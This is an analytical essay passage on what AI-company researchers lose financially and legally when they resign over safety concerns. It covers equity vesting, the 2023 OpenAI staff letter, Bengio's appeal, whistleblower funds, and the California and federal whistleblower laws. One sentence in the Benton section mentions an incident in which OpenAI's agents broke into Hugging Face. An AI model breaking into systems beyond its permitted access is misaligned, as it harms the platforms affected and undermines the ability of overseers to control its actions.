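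The best-known evidence on what happens to people who do speak comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009; final version 2010). They traced who had exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, 216 cases in the published version. In a 2007 draft, employees accounted for 19% of the discoveries, industry regulators for 16% and the media for 14%.

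Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a forensic accounting firm, quotes a draft paper's finding that in 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower alleged that they "were fired, quit under duress, or had significantly altered responsibilities".

Using 82% in the table of expected losses would be a mistake because the figure includes people whose duties changed but who kept their jobs, and would have kept their unvested stock. It also relies on the whistleblowers' own allegations in perhaps 40 cases at most. These employees exposed major frauds to outsiders. The study would not include someone who raised a problem internally and saw her managers fix it, so it provides little evidence about the risk of an ordinary internal objection.

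Dyck and colleagues also found that money could encourage employees to speak up. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. A researcher who thinks her company is taking reckless but legal risks can't expect such a reward, because she has no fraud to report.

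### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him, and most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, with a largely new board.

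Microsoft's offers greatly reduced the financial cost of resigning from OpenAI. The employees who signed the letter threatening to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match their pay. Staying also carried a financial risk. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy units from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

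The table shows where the OpenAI employee in the earlier example, with $3 million in vested units and $2 million unvested, would have stood that November. It uses the invented assumptions that a mass departure would have cut the value of OpenAI's units by 80% and that Microsoft would have replaced her unvested units in full.

| Outcome | Vested units | Unvested units or replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
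| Altman returns and nobody leaves | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Most staff leave and she goes with them | $600,000 | $2 million | $2.6 million |
| Most staff leave and she stays | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |

If her colleagues left, she did better by leaving too. But she did best if the threat worked and nobody had to leave, because she then kept all her units and could sell some in the planned sale. Her stock, which would normally have discouraged her from opposing the people in charge, now gave her a strong reason to oppose the board.

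Signing together also protected the staff from dismissal, because a company that can replace one critic can't keep operating after dismissing 700 of its 770 employees. If the collective letter cut the risk of dismissal to 1%, a person with $12.5 million in unvested equity would face an expected loss of $125,000 from signing.

Money doesn't fully explain the letter. The board had told employees very little about its reasons, many of them admired Altman, and some later told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign and didn't want to work at Microsoft. An employee with no units might have signed for any of these reasons. Still, the episode fits Hirschman's theory closely. The staff got what they wanted because the board believed they would leave, and it believed them partly because Microsoft had offered to pay.

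Researchers who wanted their company to slow down would find it much harder to threaten to quit together, as OpenAI's employees did to bring back Altman. A rival's promise to match their pay wouldn't help if they also objected to what the rival was doing. If they succeeded, their stock would probably lose value, whereas OpenAI's employees could expect Altman's return to restore the value of theirs. The roughly 1,300 employees who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development were protected by their numbers, but they did not threaten to walk out.

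### Employee votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has planned a more formal way for employees to influence the company through a separate class of stock called Class E. The stock has no economic value and only limited votes, so employees can't use it to stop a model release or replace the chief executive.

Employees' votes could matter in a dispute over who controls the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. If the founders need the employees' votes for this, employees could protect the trust by withholding them. But they could not outvote the founders, who hold a majority of the voting power on general matters.

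A researcher who resigns very probably loses her Class E votes, because a class meant for employees would otherwise fill up with former employees. The loss would cost her no money, but it would take away one of her few formal powers and leave slightly more influence with less worried colleagues, which is again Hirschman's drain of critics on a small scale.

### The case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, has made the most prominent appeal for researchers to leave. His open letter of 8 October 2026, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), asked them to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. He said he was not judging those who stay, and granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

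His main argument is that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejects the idea that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that it must get there first because only it will behave morally. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. If he is right, a researcher who stays to make one company safer is helping it compete in a race that nobody can run safely.

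Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluation organisation METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but he attributes that partly to luck.

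Benton's move is also a partial counterexample to the objection that people who leave lose their influence. At METR he can examine several companies' systems instead of one, and publish criticism without risking a grant from the company he criticizes. But he loses some access, since outside evaluators see only what a company shows them.

Bengio offers researchers another place to work. He runs LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, with plans for billions more. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, though it does not appear to be a financial one. The sum is large for a nonprofit, but at OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock pay, $200 million would match one year's awards for only about 133 people and leave nothing for computing power. Most of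 those who answered his appeal would have to accept much lower pay.

Some people would leave even if it changed nothing, because they think it is wrong to take part. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in 1973. Someone offers George, an unemployed chemist, a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist who will do it faster. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because a person is responsible in a special way for what he himself does. A researcher who agrees with Williams will not be persuaded to stay by evidence that the company would quickly replace her.

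### The case for staying

A person can accept most of the warning and stay. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger a month before Bengio's appeal, but he kept his job. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a trap in which everyone involved believes the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever is least worried.

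The argument from replacement is that if Hubinger resigned, Anthropic would appoint someone else, perhaps someone who worried less. The company would keep building models, and its safety research might get worse. This is a serious reason for a safety researcher to stay, but a weaker one for a researcher like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. If the company could easily replace him, his leaving would slow it very little, but staying would also have done little to make it safer.

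The influence of an employee who stays depends on what her job allows her to do. Clark borrows the term "operational maneuvering room" from the legal philosopher David Luban to discuss officials who stayed in government to resist or soften policies. A researcher who decides which tests a model must pass has a lot of this room, while one who carries out someone else's training plan has almost none. Even Coxon told students that technically minded people could still contribute inside the companies for about a year.

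Shapiro defends staying with the example of Robert Bork. During the Watergate scandal in October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it. Bork, the next in line, thought Cox should keep his job but carried out the order because he feared that another resignation would cripple the department. He stayed on, kept the special prosecution force running, and appointed a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, whose work helped end Nixon's presidency.

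Shapiro, writing in 1976, thought Bork might have lost a seat on the Supreme Court by his decision. But in a memoir published after his death, Bork recalled that after he dismissed Cox, Nixon promised him the next vacancy. Nixon never had another vacancy to fill, and nothing shows that Bork acted in the hope of one. His public-spirited reason for staying may have been sincere, but staying also suited his career. A researcher who believes she can do the most good by keeping a job that pays her millions likewise has both a public-spirited and a personal reason to stay.

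Bengio admits that he deceived himself in this way. For years he played down colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He was a university professor then, so he was drawn mainly by the work, not by unvested stock. Reducing the money employees forfeit when they leave AI companies would remove one source of self-deception but leave others, such as interesting problems, admired colleagues and a sense of being at the centre of events.

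Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, so he doesn't seem to have convinced himself that the danger is small. If pay distorts the judgement of people like him, it is more likely to distort their estimate of how much they achieve by staying. That estimate is hard to check, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without them.

People who leave can deceive themselves as well. Shapiro suspects that many protesters want public vindication, and that some who go quietly are more open to the possibility of being wrong. A tired or sidelined researcher may find it comforting to think of her departure as a moral act.

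Hirschman noticed another difficulty, which applies especially strongly to AI. Unlike a customer who stops using a bad railway, a person who leaves an organisation that endangers everyone is still exposed to the harm it does, so she still cares what it does. This gives her a reason to stay and try to prevent the worst, and the reason seems stronger as the organisation gets worse. By this logic, someone could treat every new alarming incident as proof that she is needed more than ever, and never leave.

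A researcher who wants to guard against this can decide in advance what would make her resign. She might write down that she'll resign if the company releases a model against the advice of its own safety team, or if managers reject three serious objections in a year without giving reasons. She can also ask herself whether she would still come to work if all her stock vested tonight. The written commitment is more useful if she gives a copy to a friend outside the company who owns none of its stock and can ask her about it later.

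## Ways to make leaving cheaper

Companies, donors and legislators could reduce what a researcher loses by resigning, and she can prepare for the loss herself if she starts early enough. Most of the proposals would make vested stock easier to sell or stop companies from attaching conditions to it. Few of them would reduce the $12.5 million in unvested stock that the hypothetical researcher forfeits by leaving after 18 months.

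### Changes to ordinary company terms

Dropping the cliff, as OpenAI has done, lets people who leave in their first months keep some stock. More frequent vesting helps everyone a little. On average, an employee whose stock vests quarterly leaves a month and a half after her last vesting date, compared with half a month if it vests monthly. The switch would save the invented researcher about $417,000 on average. Google already vests its larger starting grants monthly. Under both changes, people who stay only briefly get no more stock than they earned in the months they worked, though companies may object to giving them any.

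Equal access to share sales helps former employees who own stock they can't easily sell. In 2024, OpenAI promised them the same sale limits as current staff. Anthropic let them take part in its buybacks. Former employees earned their stock on the same terms as current staff and often have nowhere else to sell it. These are reasons to include them, even though a company might object that it holds these sales to keep current staff happy and that former employees use up some of the money available. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a company can use its control over tender offers to make employees sign broad promises of silence. Writing equal access into the stock plan would weaken that threat more than a promise that managers can withdraw.

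Longer exercise periods protect people who can't raise the money to exercise vested options within 90 days of leaving. In 2015, Pinterest let staff with at least two years' service exercise their options up to seven years after leaving. Shareholders may dislike not knowing for years how many new shares former employees will claim, but they already accept the same uncertainty about current employees, who can often wait up to ten years.

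Removing non-disparagement terms, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they have done, lets people criticize a company without risking stock they have earned. The company can still sue former employees for defamation if they spread lies about it, and their confidentiality agreements still cover its trade secrets.

### Early vesting for people who resign over safety

A company could also let anyone who resigns over safety keep some of her unvested stock, for example by crediting her with 12 extra months of service. If the invented researcher resigns after 18 months with that credit, four more instalments vest, worth $5 million in total, and her loss falls from $12.5 million to $7.5 million. At a 37% tax rate, she takes home about $3.15 million of the $5 million.

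She would still have a reason to wait. Staying another quarter would reduce her loss to $6.25 million, saving her $1.25 million, the same as before. She could leave over safety without forfeiting any of the grant only in its final year.

Many executives have contracts that let them resign for "good reason", such as a demotion, a pay cut or a forced move to another city, and receive some of what they would get if the company dismissed them without cause. That can include early vesting. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) suggests accelerated vesting for employees of AI companies too, but as compensation for retaliation, so a researcher who resigned by choice would not receive it.

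If companies offered early vesting to people who resign over safety, a researcher with $5 million in unvested equity who was leaving anyway could collect it by claiming safety as the reason. Suppose 100 researchers with that much unvested equity leave in a year, and five of them sincerely object to the company's conduct. Early vesting would cost the company $25 million if only those five claimed it, and $500 million if all 100 did.

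Somebody would therefore have to check claims that a resignation was a protest. An outside arbitrator would be more credible than the researcher's manager, whose own decisions may be the subject of the objection, or the board, which may want to avoid an embarrassing finding. The arbitrator would only have to decide whether the researcher had objected in writing while still employed and whether the objection concerned a risk to the public, not whether the researcher was right about the danger. The company could also hold back the extra stock for a year and deliver it only if the researcher hadn't joined a competitor, which would deter most people who were leaving for better pay from claiming it.

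These tests would still misclassify some people. Someone already planning to retire could pass by writing a memo raising concerns six months beforehand. Jacob Coxon would have failed the competitor test when he left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, but he would presumably have passed it when he left Anthropic. If his grant there vested over the usual four years, 12 extra months of vesting would have let him keep about a third of it.

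A company could avoid judging motives by listing qualifying events, as "good reason" clauses do. For example, it might offer early vesting to any researcher who resigns within 60 days of the release of a model that failed the company's safety tests. People who wanted to leave anyway could take advantage of this, but only after the company had broken its rule. However, this would not help someone like Coxon, who objected to the whole race and did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach.

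Employers have a legitimate interest in keeping their staff. A project may depend on a few people who would take months to replace, and investors accept dilution from stock grants partly because the grants keep employees from leaving. Early vesting for everyone who leaves would defeat that purpose, but a 12-month credit for safety objections would preserve most of it, since the hypothetical researcher would still forfeit $7.5 million. Companies might also respond by hiring fewer people who worry about AI risk, which is harder to rule out because interviewers can easily find out a candidate's views.

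### Money from outside the company

In May 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo appeared to have lost his vested units, one of his supporters suggested raising money to replace part of them, both to thank him and to encourage others to refuse OpenAI's exit agreement. Someone else thought it might be better to fund a lawsuit, since a ruling against OpenAI would help every former employee. The lawsuit was probably the better idea. OpenAI withdrew its threat to take away vested units that same month, so donors who had compensated Kokotajlo would have paid for a loss he apparently never suffered. They could have guarded against this by lending him the money and asking for repayment only if he kept the units.

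Replacing unvested stock would be far more expensive. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant. That amount would not fully compensate even three people in the invented researcher's position. The $12.5 million needed to compensate one of them could instead pay 25 researchers $250,000 a year for two years. They would still forfeit their stock, but those staying only because they needed an income could afford to leave.

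Stan expects the next wave of safety funding to depend on the AI companies' stock market listings. Some of the donors will presumably own stock in those companies, and they could lose money if a critic they support succeeds.

Smaller funds already help with other costs. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* lists three organisations that support whistleblowers from AI companies:

- LASST pays legal costs in cases about AI safety, for people with legal problems in the United States.
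- Psst.org can also pay for living expenses during proceedings, security, mental health care and help with changing careers, though it pays outside lawyers only to a limited extent.
- The Signals Network covers a similar range of costs, including outside lawyers, but not long-term living expenses.

LASST's fund may no longer be operating. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it as inactive in April 2026, and AIWI's list is older, dating from November 2025.

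None of the three funds lists forfeited stock among the costs it covers. Their grants would be most useful to a researcher whose vested stock is locked up, or who needs a lawyer because her former employer has attached a new condition to that stock. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000, so a modest grant could pay the whole bill. But the funds are for whistleblowers, so someone who resigns over a disagreement with her company's strategy may not qualify.

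Whistleblower awards are larger but apply in even fewer situations. Several American programmes pay people who report violations 10% to 30% of what the government recovers. For an award to replace $12.5 million, the government would have to recover between about $42 million and $125 million, depending on the percentage. AIWI puts the average award under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, at only about $140,000. The government pays only when a case succeeds, which should limit any temptation to exaggerate.

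The proposed federal law on AI whistleblowers offers no awards, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Employees may still be able to seek awards through the existing programme for securities violations, for example if a listed company misleads investors about its technology. Anthropic's employees could be eligible now that the company has listed, but not for complaints about lawful risks. OpenAI's old agreements allegedly made employees give up such awards, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that the company says it has since corrected the agreements.

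Compensation also makes a resignation weaker evidence of sincerity, because the researcher gives up less. But the public would hear from more sincere researchers. In the earlier example of 200 worried researchers, twice as many sincere ones left when resigning was free.

Who pays a researcher after she resigns matters less if she brings evidence that people can check, such as test results or internal emails. A general warning that a company is reckless depends more on her credibility, and she could protect some of it by accepting only enough money to cover her living costs and publishing the amount. Money she didn't expect when she resigned does not weaken the signal from her resignation, but after a few such payments, other researchers would start to expect them.

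### Savings and pledges to charity

A researcher can make a future resignation easier by selling some stock while she still likes her job. Suppose the invented researcher spends $10,000 a month and wants to save two years of expenses, or $240,000. After 18 months, 60,000 of her shares have vested, and she has 37,800 left if the company withholds 37% for tax. She can raise the money by selling 1,920 of them, about 5%. At a private company, she may have to wait for a tender offer before she can sell.

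If she sells early, she will miss any later rise in the price, as Anthropic's first sellers did, but only on a twentieth of her shares. Keeping her spending down may be harder. If she takes on a mortgage that she can pay only with newly vested stock, savings meant to last two years will run out much sooner. Selling early and spending less won't reduce the $12.5 million she forfeits, but they will make the loss easier to bear.

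Some researchers plan to give much of their stock away. In its job advertisements, Anthropic used to offer a three-to-one match on employees' donations of stock, up to half of an employee's grant. It later offered a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. An employee can't donate stock she doesn't yet own, so if she leaves before the shares she pledged have vested, the charity presumably loses both those shares and the match on them.

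Suppose the hypothetical researcher had pledged half her unvested stock under a three-to-one match. Resigning would then cost her only $6.25 million personally, because she meant to give away the rest. But her charities would lose $25 million, $6.25 million from her and $18.75 million from the company. If she cares about those charities, the pledge makes resigning harder, and staying for their sake feels much less selfish than staying for her own.

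Giving away vested stock avoids this problem, because the charity keeps it whatever she does next. It also leaves her with less to lose if she later criticizes the company and the share price falls. She should keep enough to live on, since she can't take the gift back.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four still there signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

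| Request | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no retaliation through vested stock | OpenAI and Anthropic say they have dropped non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements, and OpenAI has withdrawn its threat to vested units |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | California requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but not one to an independent organisation |
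| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Some employees do so, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, but mostly at their own risk |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Neither California's AI law nor the proposed federal one protects this |

AIWI credits Kokotajlo's disclosures, the letter and a complaint to the SEC with prompting OpenAI and Anthropic to cancel their non-disparagement agreements. The letter probably had little effect, since both companies say they began dropping the terms before it came out. Kelsey Piper's articles in May are a more likely cause.

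The letter probably had more influence on legislation. AIWI says the case helped shape California's SB 53, a Michigan bill and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. But it notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill, already had whistleblower provisions.

The request to protect people who publish confidential information is the most controversial, because a leak could help competitors. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the Right to Warn letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Under the letter's proposal, publication becomes a last resort once companies provide an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns.

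The letter included a request that companies not interfere with vested stock, but none of its four requests covered unvested stock. A company could grant all four and still let the hypothetical researcher forfeit her $12.5 million.

### What whistleblower laws protect

SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger, but it covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who worked on pre-training, might not have qualified. As Sayidali and colleagues note, the danger must also be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law separately protects reports that a company has broken SB 53.

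The federal bill would protect more people and more kinds of report, so Gantt considers it better. The table compares the two with New York's general whistleblower law, which applies to employers in every industry.

| | Who may report | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company |
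| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, security vulnerabilities and breaches of federal law involving AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with authority to act |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and breaches of law | Supervisors and public bodies |

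New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and appears to leave whistleblower protection to the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois also has a general whistleblower law, which has covered substantial dangers to public health and safety since 2025. It applies whether or not the state's new AI law adds protections for whistleblowers.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups soon endorsed it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no progress since the bill's introduction and listed only one of the 23 members of the committee responsible for it as a cosponsor. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had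 become law by early December, when Congress was still working on the defence bill.

Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill but want to change several parts of it. The bill would protect an employee who reports a danger only if the employee can show that the company failed to respond appropriately. It doesn't define "appropriately", so the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise.

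Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which the proposed rule could matter. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and under the rule OpenAI would have to prove its account.

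Under the bill, an employee who wins a retaliation case could get her job back, along with double back pay and legal costs, but it's unclear whether back pay includes stock. Gitau and colleagues consider the law on unvested stock unsettled, and cite a California ruling, Shah v. Skillz, that stock options are not wages. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back an employee's equity.

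Suppose the hypothetical researcher earns a salary of $300,000, and her company dismisses her after 18 months for reporting a danger to a regulator. If she wins her case a year later, double back pay on her salary alone is $600,000. If the court also counts the $5 million of stock that would have vested that year as back pay, the total is $10.6 million. If she also got her job back, the rest of her grant could start vesting again.

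If she had resigned by choice over the same danger, she would get nothing under the federal bill, because the company had not retaliated against her. The same is true under SB 53 and the general laws in New York and Illinois. She could recover something only by proving constructive discharge, and going to the press first would make that harder, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects statements to the public.
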